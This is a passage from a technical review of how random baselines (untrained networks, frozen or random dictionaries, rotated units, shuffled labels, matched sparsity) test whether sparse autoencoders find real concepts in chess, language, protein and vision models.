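Linear probes recover almost the whole board from the trained networks' activations, so the SAE's lower coverage comes from the SAE or the single-latent rule, not from missing information in the network. A probe on the random chess network reaches only 0.26, so a linear method can't recover most of the information there, and no SAE could be expected to do much better.

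Othello has the higher floor, partly because its properties are more common and partly because its inputs reveal more about the board. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc, so the list of tokens so far shows which squares are occupied. It doesn't directly show whose discs are on them, because discs change colour during play.

An SAE can score well on coverage by detecting only which squares are full. Suppose it had one latent per square, which switched on when the square was full. For "my disc is here" and "your disc is here", this latent would have perfect recall and a precision of about one half, so its F1 would be about 0.67. That is higher than the trained network's 0.52, even though these latents don't distinguish colours. The random network's SAE scored only 0.27, so it had no such set of latents. But the trained network's 0.52 doesn't establish on its own that its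 SAE separates the colours. The reconstruction score of 0.95 is much better evidence, because latents with a precision of one half don't count towards it.

### What sets the floor

The chess scores for individual properties show more clearly what a random network can contain. The reconstruction column helps separate real matches from latents that are just active most of the time. A latent whose activation doesn't depend on the position can't reach a precision of 0.95 unless the property holds in at least 95% of positions.

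| Chess property | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random network | Reconstruction, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Player to move may still castle | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Squares the player can move to | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
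| Player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| A move needs extra notation | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| There is a pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| There is a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Piece on a square | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

(The last row gives 0.41 for the trained network, not 0.48, presumably because it comes from a different SAE.)

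The first four properties have high scores in both random-network columns. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to correlations with the move number or with the notation. Players start with a queen, two bishops and the right to castle, and usually lose them as the game goes on. A latent that is active early in the game can therefore predict all three without encoding the position. Castling also leaves a distinctive mark in the transcript.

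For "can give check" and "needs extra notation", the reconstruction scores of 0.03 and 0.00 support the earlier guess that the coverage of 0.52 comes from dense latents.

The score for being in check is low even though chess notation marks check with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+". Karvonen and colleagues recorded every activation a few characters later, at the full stop after the next move number. A trained network learns to carry the plus sign forward to that point. An untrained one has not learned to treat it differently from the other characters, and its attention layers probably blend it into a rough average of the whole transcript. The same would apply to en passant, which depends entirely on the last move.

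A concept has a high floor if it can be identified from surface features of the input at the position where the researcher records the activation. These features include the current token, its position in the text, and perhaps a rough average of the earlier tokens. A concept that depends on one particular earlier token, or on combining several of them in the right order, has a low floor.

Karvonen and colleagues show how much the list of concepts matters. Their example is an SAE trained on the first layer of their trained chess network, where probes find very little information about the board. The SAE's board reconstruction score was 0.01, but it rose to 0.52 when they also counted pieces still on their starting squares, because early in the game the position in the transcript is enough to guess most of the board. Leaving these pieces out lowers the score of the linear probe, a good detector,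 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

### Whether games or language are the fairer test

The board-game results suggest that a random network is easy to tell from a trained one, but the Pythia results suggest the opposite. Heap and colleagues argue that the games are a poor guide to language. Language is sparse because words like "serendipitous" are rare, and these rare words have meanings of their own. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, so an SAE is less likely to find it.

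Rarity can't be the main difference, because the random network does badly on the 768 chess properties even though they are fairly sparse, with an average base rate of at most 4%. Meaning is a stronger explanation, since a language model's tokens are often concepts already, whereas the character "f" in a chess transcript isn't. Karvonen and colleagues also took every chess activation from the same character, which widens the gap further. A latent for the current token, which is what random language models mostly provide, is useless there.

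The two studies also measure different things. An explanation score measures whether a latent can be described at all, and "active on the word Stark" is a fine description. Coverage measures whether latents match concepts that someone chose in advance. An SAE on a random language model would presumably do very well if those concepts were individual words, but much worse if they were things the text only implies.

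Board games are a better test than language of whether an SAE can find something that a network had to compute, because the transcript doesn't show the board. But an untrained network's low coverage on board games isn't good evidence that its coverage will be low in other domains. For language, a researcher has to measure the untrained network's coverage with the same list of concepts used for the trained one.

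### Text classification

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs on language models, includes a comparison with labelled concepts such as a person's profession, the topic of a news article or the language of a text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's final weights and once with its initial ones.

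Probes trained directly on the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The probes read the average activation over all tokens in a text, which in a random model is roughly a scrambled word count. Word counts are often enough to recognise a dentist's biography or a French sentence, which helps explain the random model's 84%.

The SAEs on the trained model were clearly better on most measures, especially when a probe could use only a few latents. On the random model, the SAEs did about as well as a probe on the raw activations or worse, so they added little to the information already available from the words. Scores for automatic explanations were only slightly higher for the trained model. This is in line with the Pythia results of Heap and colleagues, although SAEBench used a different version of the test.

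One measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), favoured the random model. It tests whether an SAE stores different classes in separate latents. For each class $i$, one sets the latents most relevant to that class to zero and observes how much accuracy each probe loses. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the latents for class $i$, then

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \underset{i=j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

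The printed formula has the signs reversed, which would give good SAEs negative scores. With the signs corrected, if removing the "dentist" latents makes the dentist probe drop 20 points and the other probes drop 2 points on average, the score is 18 points.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the reversal. They designed most of their measures to compare SAEs on the same model, and TPP measures changes in accuracy within one model. The probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, so the two models' scores may not be comparable.

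This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the random model scored higher. A lower starting point should make large losses harder. If guessing gives 50%, a probe at 84% can lose 34 points before it is no better than guessing, and a probe at 94% can lose 44. A more likely explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the random model's probe for dentists relies on a handful of words such as "dental", so removing 20 latents could remove most of its evidence. In a trained model, the evidence may be spread over many latents that respond to context, so removing 20 would lower the probe's accuracy less. TPP would then be working as intended, but it would give the random model a higher score for having a simpler representation.

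Sentiment shows the same dependence on words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a version of the language model BERT with fully random weights, averages its activations over each of 300 film-review sentences, and trains a simple probe to tell positive from negative. The probe does better than chance on held-out sentences. Inferring from this that the network computes sentiment would be an error, which the paper calls a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, because the probe only shows that sentiment can be decoded from the activations. The paper also notes that the hard cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Correcting for the number of comparisons can't catch these, because the signal is real.

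### Protein language models

Protein language models read a protein as a string of amino acids, one token each. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the small model ESM-2-8M and compared the latents with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural domains. As a control, it shuffled the values within each of the language model's weight matrices and repeated the procedure.

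A latent counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to select it and on a separate set, which guards against chance matches. The SAEs matched 143 concepts across the layers of the trained network and none on the shuffled network. But the shuffled network still gave hundreds of latents that each tracked a single type of amino acid, such as glycine. These latents are the protein equivalent of the "Stark" latent, because the amino acid is the current token.

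The way Simon and Zou compute F1 helps explain why these latents matched no biological concept. They count a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it, so a glycine latent has high recall for almost any long domain. But its precision is very low, because most glycines lie outside any particular type of domain. The threshold of 0.5 also excludes weak matches, so the random network may contain more information about the concepts than the count suggests. The trained network had a small advantage, with 20 SAEs per layer compared with six for the shuffled one, but this could hardly account for a difference of 143 to none.

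Comparing models of different sizes gives less direct evidence. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, using dictionaries of the same size and sparsity and 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. The SAEs on the larger model covered 48.9% of the concepts, and those on the smaller model covered 15% to 20%. Both models receive the same amino acids as input, so the increase probably reflects what the larger model learned. However, the larger model's activations also have many more dimensions in which to preserve information about the input, so only a randomised version of that model could settle whether learning explains the increase.

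*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structures, reports that 13.7% of a trained SAE's latents match a Swiss-Prot label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Because this difference comes from training the dictionary rather than the network, an untrained dictionary cannot replace an untrained network as a control.

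## Random baselines and what each one removes

Researchers use the term "random baseline" both for a dictionary with random atoms and for a network with random weights. Each baseline replaces a different part of the experiment with noise and keeps the rest unchanged, so beating it is evidence only about the part it replaces.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it keeps | What a higher score than the baseline's shows |
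|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned | The inputs, the architecture and a normally trained SAE | Training the network made the concepts easier to find |
| Wholly random dictionary | Everything the SAE learned | The trained network and the number of latents | Training the SAE helped |
| Dictionary with one half frozen at random | Learning in the encoder or the decoder | Learning in the other half | Training the frozen half would have helped |
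| Random rotation of the units | Any special role of individual units | All the information in the layer and the number of units | The concepts line up with units better than with arbitrary directions |
| Shuffled concept labels | The link between labels and inputs | The dictionary and each concept's base rate | The match is better than density and luck would give |
| Random concept directions | The orientation of the concepts relative to the atoms | The dictionary, including the width of its cone | The atoms cover these directions better than arbitrary ones |

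Freezing either the encoder or the atoms of a dictionary at random values affects each kind of coverage differently. Cone coverage does not depend on the encoder, so a dictionary with frozen random atoms scores the same as a fully random one, even if its encoder is trained. Best-match coverage does not depend on the atoms, so with a frozen random encoder and a TopK rule, training the decoder does not change the score.

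In the satellite experiments of Benson and colleagues, full training added 28 map classes at the higher threshold, and training the encoder alone accounted for 22 of them.

### Rotating the units

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looked for concepts in single units of image networks, using an early form of coverage as the score. It counted a unit as "on" at the 0.5% of image locations where its activation was highest, then compared those locations with human-labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, such as lamps or the colour black. A unit detected a concept if the IoU of the two regions was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. The score was the number of distinct concepts detected, with each unit counting only for its best match.

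Bau and colleagues tested the default assumption at the time, that arbitrary mixtures of units are as interpretable as the units themselves. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes. Each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

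Neither density nor the number of units can explain this drop, because every unit is on at the same share of locations before and after the rotation, and the number of units stays the same. A unit that is on at a random 0.5% of locations also has an expected IoU of at most 0.005, far below the threshold. Arbitrary axes were enough to reach the remaining 20% of the count, so that 20% is the floor.

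*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the full rotation on versions of AlexNet trained on two other image collections, and the count falls significantly in both. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports no drop for networks without an activation function at the layer tested. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special role. The networks without one also had far fewer units that matched a concept before rotation, so there were fewer matches for rotation to remove.

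Rotating an SAE's latents would be a less fair comparison. An SAE might have 160 of its 73,728 latents active, and a random rotation would mix them into units that are almost never exactly zero. The rotated version would then differ in density as well as orientation, unless one also fixed the share of inputs on which each unit counts as on, as Bau and colleagues did.

Similar controls soon appeared for other interpretability methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction, by randomising the weights of image classifiers. Some maps barely changed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word a random label, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels.

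Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied two such controls to SAEs. They amplified a latent while Gemma 2 9B was writing, and measured how much the resulting text helped another language model guess the latent's description. One control used a randomly initialised SAE, and the other gave the real latents randomly chosen descriptions. The trained SAE with its own descriptions scored significantly differently from both. Because amplifying any latent strongly enough can have an obvious effect, they compared interventions only at the same strength, measured by how much those interventions changed the model's predictions.

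### Dictionaries with one half frozen

Korznikov and colleagues used more demanding baselines, in which part of the SAE still learns. They trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 32 on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. For each fully trained SAE, they trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random initial directions and only the encoder learns.
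- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random projection of the activation and only the decoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, both halves learn, but each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

They compared these on three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most. A second copy then used the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activated the latent. The score is the share it sorted correctly, averaged over 200 latents.

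Single-latent probing used the latent whose average activity differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. A classifier then had to predict the concept from that latent alone. Like best-match coverage, this method uses only the top-scoring latent out of tens of thousands.

Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If it succeeds, the model writes that Paris is in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

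In the headline result, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on single-latent probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for full training. The three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
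|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on causal editing but does worse at probing. The soft-frozen decoder also comes close to full training on interpretability, where only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and choosing the best baseline for each test makes the baselines look stronger.

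The frozen baselines are still strong. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder retains 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder retains 62%. The frozen decoder does contain some information from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the atoms' directions are drawn uniformly instead, the explained variance is 0.430 and the probing score is 0.669.

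Korznikov and colleagues also consider whether SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents, which a single-latent test would miss. They argue that the modest gaps in five-latent probing count against this. But in five of the six combinations of layer and SAE design, the trained SAE's lead over the best frozen one is larger with five latents than with one. In the table, the lead grows from 0.029 to 0.052.

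### How firm the gaps are

Korznikov and colleagues compared each restricted SAE with a fully trained counterpart, which gives 30 comparisons per test when different random initialisations are counted separately. They trained every SAE three times with different random seeds and checked whether full training scored significantly higher. It did in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for causal editing.

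This result is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because full training wins most of the comparisons. The others don't show that the methods perform equally, since three runs can't reliably detect moderate differences. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the gap in probing scores between a fully trained BatchTopK SAE (0.766) and one with a frozen decoder (0.709) was not significant.

An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it never changes the intended fact but preserves all the others. On Llama-3-8B and the later Gemma layer, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. Similar scores for trained and frozen SAEs in these two layers are therefore weak evidence about either. Most of the useful evidence from this test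 comes from layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAEs reach 0.72.

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for 10 of the 19 non-significant results on probing and causal editing, although it appears in only 12 of the 60 comparisons. Full training performs significantly better in 39 of the other 48. Much of the case that random dictionaries match trained ones therefore depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder is.

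Korznikov and colleagues introduced a baseline that keeps each atom within a set range of its random starting direction, because atoms stayed close to their initial directions early in training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms had moved little. They suggest that SAEs may improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training. They also calculate that the chance of a given concept direction lying within the permitted range of any atom is less than 1 in $10^{315}$.

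That calculation rules out an atom pointing exactly at the concept, but leaves room for a great deal of partial alignment. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its initial direction has a component of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

at right angles to it, and training can point this component wherever it likes. Since a random initial direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept, the atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept. The best of 73,728 purely random atoms would reach only about 0.09. Every soft-frozen atom can therefore align with a concept of its own far better than the luckiest random atom could.

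Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, probing from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The drops in probing and causal editing are small, which supports the view that these tests don't require well-aligned atoms. But even under the tightest limit, an atom can reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a concept, and the encoder learns without restriction, so the soft-frozen decoder is best understood as a constrained SAE rather than a random one.

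### Recovery when the true directions are known

A small gap between trained and frozen SAEs could mean that the trained SAE found little, or that the tests can't detect what it found. Synthetic data can distinguish these explanations because the true directions are known. The earlier result of 3 out of 3,200 directions recovered came from data in which every direction was equally common. In their main summary of the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues report that three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the true directions while explaining about 71% of the variance.

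The three SAEs that failed were BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). TopK did much better. The SAEs had favourable settings, so a dictionary of the wrong size or a badly chosen L0 can't explain these failures.

The artificial directions activated independently of each other, unlike concepts in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and measured the average best cosine between true and learned directions. With an L0 target of 100, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance. So TopK's lead doesn't depend on the features being independent, at least in this benchmark.

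On Gemma-2-2B, frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one. But if a frozen SAE can do well on these tests without recovering the true directions, its good scores can't show that the trained one failed to recover them. So the result doesn't establish Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's good recovery on artificial data is an artefact of that simplified setting.

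### What a good frozen score means

An SAE with a frozen decoder still has an encoder trained on real activations, and one with a frozen encoder still has a trained decoder. In the causal editing test, the choice of which latents to copy is also trained. A good score from a half-frozen SAE therefore doesn't come from noise. The network may represent a concept so strongly that a detector can pick it up from many different directions. In that case the concept is real, but the SAE deserves less credit for finding it.

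The frozen encoder is the best test of this for probing, because each latent's response is a random projection that training can't improve. Its score of 0.638 must come from what the network's activations already contain and from choosing the best of many projections. The score doesn't separate these two sources. It also doesn't measure how much the network learned, because an untrained network's activations contain some concepts too. Measuring that requires running the same frozen SAE on an untrained network and scoring it with the same labels. Heap and colleagues also call for randomised baselines to become routine.

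Korznikov and colleagues reply that they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, and that their results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They were less cautious about the first version of their paper, describing SAEs in a short summary of it as "barely better than random baselines" and concluding in its abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract they submitted to the ICML conference in 2026, they conclude only that current metrics aren't enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

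The experiments on real models support the narrower conclusion. The broader one depends mostly on the artificial data, where one of the four designs did well. Even the narrower conclusion matters for coverage. If a half-random dictionary scores nearly as high as a trained one on the same list, the trained score is weak evidence that SAE training found the concepts, whether or not the network learned them.

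### Shuffled labels

Another baseline keeps the dictionary fixed and randomises the concepts. For best-match coverage, this means shuffling each concept's labels across the inputs and rerunning the whole calculation, including the search for the best latent and threshold. Shuffling preserves the base rate, so an always-on latent scores the same with the real and the shuffled labels. The search also has just as many chances to find a match by luck. The shuffled score therefore directly measures how much density and selection contribute.

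A plain shuffle removes too much for some concepts. In chess, a latent that is active early in the game predicts whether the player still has a queen. Shuffling labels across all positions breaks that link, so the latent would score above the baseline without having detected a queen. Shuffling labels only among positions with the same move number solves this, because a latent that tracks only the move number should score about the same before and after the shuffle. The same approach works for any surface feature a researcher can identify in advance.

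### Random concept directions

For cone coverage, the equivalent step is to replace the concept directions. Rocchi and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, using a CBM with random initial weights and the same number of concepts as the trained one. Together with their earlier sanity check, this fills three cells of a two-by-two design:

| | Real concept directions | Random concept directions |
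|---|---|---|
| Trained dictionary | 0.248 | 0.098 |
| Random dictionary | 0.650 | Not reported |

The random dictionary scores far better than the trained one in the first column. In the first row, the trained dictionary covers real concepts two and a half times as well as random concepts. The second comparison is more informative because both scores come from the same dictionary, so the overall width of its cone affects both.

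The two dictionaries in the plane from the earlier section show why subtracting the score for random directions helps. The three atoms at 120 degrees cover every direction completely, so the difference between real and random concepts is always zero. The narrow pair covers random directions with an average score of 0.31. For a concept inside its wedge, coverage is 1 and the difference is 0.69. For the curved beak, at right angles to the wedge, coverage is 0.03 and the difference is −0.28. The difference is large only for a dictionary that points towards the concept, whereas the three arbitrary atoms get a perfect raw score for any concept.

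The missing cell would show whether the comparison is fair. A random dictionary doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so its expected scores on real and random directions should be equal, provided the directions have the same lengths. Lengths matter because the L1 penalty lowers the coverage of short directions more than that of long ones.

The real concept directions are probably longer than the trained SAE's atoms. A random dictionary of the same size covers the atoms with a score of 0.515 and should score about the same on any other directions of that length, but it scores 0.650 on the real concepts. The random concept directions seem to be about as long as the atoms, because the trained dictionary covers them about as well as it covers random atoms (0.098 and 0.096).

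If so, the missing cell would be about 0.515, and the random dictionary would show a difference of 0.135 between real and random concepts even though it has learned nothing. The trained dictionary's difference is 0.150. Much of that 0.150 could come from length, but length may affect the two dictionaries differently, so subtracting one difference from the other wouldn't show how much.

A better control rotates the whole list of real concept directions at random. This preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and changes only how they are oriented relative to the atoms. If $V$ is the list, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ a random rotation, the quantity of interest is

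$$\Delta(D) = \mathrm{Cov}(V;\, D) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Cov}(RV;\, D)\big].$$

The expected value of $\Delta$ is zero for an isotropic random dictionary of any size, at any penalty. Rotating the dictionary in the opposite direction would give the same result, so this baseline is also the rotation control of Bau and colleagues, applied to atoms.

The published scores allow a rough version of this comparison in all six settings of the sanity check, with random atoms in place of rotated concepts. For ResNet-50, the real concept directions score 0.152 higher than the random atoms on the bird photographs, but only 0.033 higher on ImageNet. The same differences are 0.026 and −0.257 for DINOv2, and −0.067 and −0.437 for ViT-B/16. The real directions are longer than the atoms in every setting, which favours them, so matching the lengths would lower all six figures. Rocchi and colleagues ran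 their random-CBM test only for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, where the real directions have their largest advantage.

The negative values mean that the trained dictionary covers arbitrary directions better than it covers the concepts. This fits the earlier suggestion that the concept directions may point away from the activations.

Even a clearly positive $\Delta$ wouldn't prove that the labels matter, because the random CBM lacks training as well as labels. Rocchi and colleagues take its low scores to confirm the value of human-labelled concepts, but the missing training could also explain them. Training a CBM on a frozen network changes each concept direction by adding and subtracting activations, and an SAE's atoms also adapt to those activations. The directions and atoms could therefore end up in the same part of the space even if the labels were meaningless. A CBM trained on shuffled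 labels would be a stricter comparison, because its directions would get the same training without the link between labels and concepts.

With the random CBM, which removes that link, the trained SAE's R² falls from 0.957 to 0.707, which is still high. Latents that preserve most of the activation can predict many weighted sums of its entries, including arbitrary ones. Top-k F1 falls much more in proportion, from 0.092 to 0.011.

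The choice of concept list also needs a control. In a separate experiment on photographs of huskies and wolves, Rocchi and colleagues kept one SAE fixed and changed only the number of concepts in the CBM. Coverage was 0.713 with 70 concepts, 0.566 with 35 and 0.572 with 10. Without random directions matched to each list, one can't tell whether the SAE fits the longest list better or whether that list's CBM has longer directions.

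The difference $\Delta$ between the scores for real and random concepts is uninformative when the cone fills the whole space. Without a penalty, both scores are then 1 and $\Delta$ is zero, even if the dictionary contains an atom for every concept. This control is therefore useful for large dictionaries only if each recipe has to use few atoms.

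## Matching sparsity and dictionary size

A random dictionary's coverage depends on how many atoms it has and how many of them a recipe may use. A trained dictionary's coverage also depends on the L0 it was trained at. If a method and its baseline differ in these settings, the gap between their scores reflects the settings as well as the training.

"Matched sparsity" usually means that two dictionaries have the same L0, the number of latents active on each input. It can also mean that both dictionaries are allowed the same number of atoms to reconstruct each concept direction. Matching L0 doesn't limit that number, since an SAE with eight latents active per image can still need hundreds of atoms to reconstruct one concept direction.

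### What a baseline has to share with the method

Latents that are active on more inputs get higher best-match coverage scores by chance. The average latent is active on a share of inputs equal to L0 divided by the number of latents. At an L0 of 160, that share is 0.2% for the 73,728 latents that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, but 1% for a dictionary of 16,000. The baseline therefore needs the same L0 and number of latents as the dictionary it is compared with.

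For cone coverage, a random dictionary needs to match only the number of atoms, not L0. L0 still matters for trained dictionaries because it affects where training moves the atoms.

Matching the number of learned parameters instead can produce dictionaries of very different sizes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs whose atoms have only a few non-zero entries. If an eighth of the entries are non-zero, an ordinary SAE with the same number of learned values has an eighth as many atoms, which may be fewer than the number of dimensions. The paper's main controls therefore keep the number of atoms and the number of active latents fixed.

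The nominal number of atoms can also be misleading. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares methods on DINOv2 with four times as many atoms as dimensions and an L0 of about 32. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, had 352 duplicated atoms, while a TopK SAE had 3. Duplicates don't widen the cone or give best-match coverage any new candidates. Dead latents, which are never active, can't help best-match coverage either, but their atoms still count toward cone coverage. Those atoms may have stayed near their random starting directions, so removing them before computing the score is safer.

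*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares its trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. In tests on program code, the trained SAE scored almost the same for C++, Java and Python (0.478, 0.480 and 0.485), while the random dictionary scored 0.317, 0.420 and 0.471. Training therefore added 0.161 for C++ but only 0.014 for Python, a difference that the trained scores alone would not show.

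The last thing to match is the number of SAEs from which the best is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each game and reported the best scores, but they seem to have trained only one on each random network. In one example from another study, Rocchi and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on CUB with ResNet-50, and its cone coverage had a standard deviation of 0.045 between seeds. If scores were normally distributed, the best of three such runs would average 0.04 above the mean, and the best of 500 would average 0.14 above it. An advantage of that size couldn't explain the chess gap of 0.48 against 0.11, but it could explain some of the small gaps for strategic properties.

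Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE and its frozen baselines the same initialisation, data order and hyperparameters. These settings may not suit both equally well, since the best learning rate for a frozen SAE may be different. Tuning the baselines separately could only have raised their scores.

### What happens when L0 rises

Rocchi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at seven values of L0, with four times as many latents as dimensions. The table gives their results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, where the SAE has 3,072 latents. The number of active latents follows from the L0 fraction.

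| L0 fraction | Active latents | Coverage | R² | Top-k F1 | Alignment of directions | Alignment of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.782 | 0.172 | 0.093 | 0.175 |
| 0.0024 | 7 | 0.011 | 0.786 | 0.171 | 0.076 | 0.211 |
| 0.005 | 15 | 0.040 | 0.798 | 0.169 | 0.061 | 0.275 |
| 0.012 | 37 | 0.659 | 0.805 | 0.171 | 0.055 | 0.317 |
| 0.024 | 74 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.313 |
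| 0.05 | 154 | 0.910 | 0.803 | 0.170 | 0.062 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 0.956 | 0.795 | 0.159 | 0.071 | 0.292 |

Coverage rises from almost zero to almost complete as more latents are active, with most of the rise between 15 and 74 active latents, while R² stays between 0.78 and 0.81. With four active latents, coverage is only 0.007, but the SAE already predicts the CBM's concept scores about as well as it does with more.

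The other settings show the same trend. With ResNet-50, coverage rises from 0.050 to 0.963 on ImageNet and from 0.147 to 0.837 on CUB. (In the densest CUB run the target was 10% of latents, but only 3.6% were active, so it is better to match the L0 that an SAE actually reaches than its target.)

### Whether size or L0 drives the score

In a separate sweep, Rocchi and colleagues raised the expansion factor from 1 to 8. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, coverage rose from 0.005 to 0.763. But they kept the L0 fraction at 0.005, so the number of active latents grew with the dictionary, from 4 to 31.

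Together, the two sweeps let us roughly separate the effects of sparsity and dictionary size. Each row below pairs an SAE from the size sweep with one from the L0 sweep that has four atoms per dimension and a similar number of active latents. All the SAEs were trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Atoms, size sweep | Active latents | Coverage | Atoms, L0 sweep | Active latents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
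| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 4 | 0.005 | 3,072 | 4 | 0.007 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,536 | 8 | 0.013 | 3,072 | 7 | 0.011 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6,144 | 31 | 0.763 | 3,072 | 37 | 0.659 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10 | 0.034 | 8,192 | 10 | 0.050 |
| ResNet-50 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.167 | 8,192 | 20 | 0.230 |
| ResNet-50 | 16,384 | 82 | 0.937 | 8,192 | 98 | 0.937 |

With four active latents, quadrupling the number of atoms barely changes the score, so most of the apparent effect of dictionary size on ImageNet comes from L0. Size matters more on CUB, where doubling the atoms from 4,096 to 8,192 raises coverage from 0.234 to 0.401 with ResNet-50 and 20 active latents.

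Rocchi and colleagues write that the best expansion factor is about 2 and that coverage saturates beyond it. Their figures don't support the claim about saturation, because coverage is at least three times as high at a factor of 8 as at a factor of 2 in all six settings.

### Better concepts or wider cones

Rocchi and colleagues conclude that denser codes recover more of the concepts but spread each one over more atoms. The alignment of activity gives this some support, since it nearly doubles between 4 and 37 active latents. But part of that increase is automatic. If a latent is on for 0.13% of images and a concept holds for 5% of them, their correlation can't exceed 0.16, even if every image that activates the latent has the concept. If the latent is on for 1.2% of images, the limit is 0.48.

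Alternatively, denser training may spread the atoms out, so that their cone contains more directions of every kind. This would explain why coverage rises sharply while R² and top-k F1 stay flat, and why individual atoms align less well with the concept directions than at the lowest L0.

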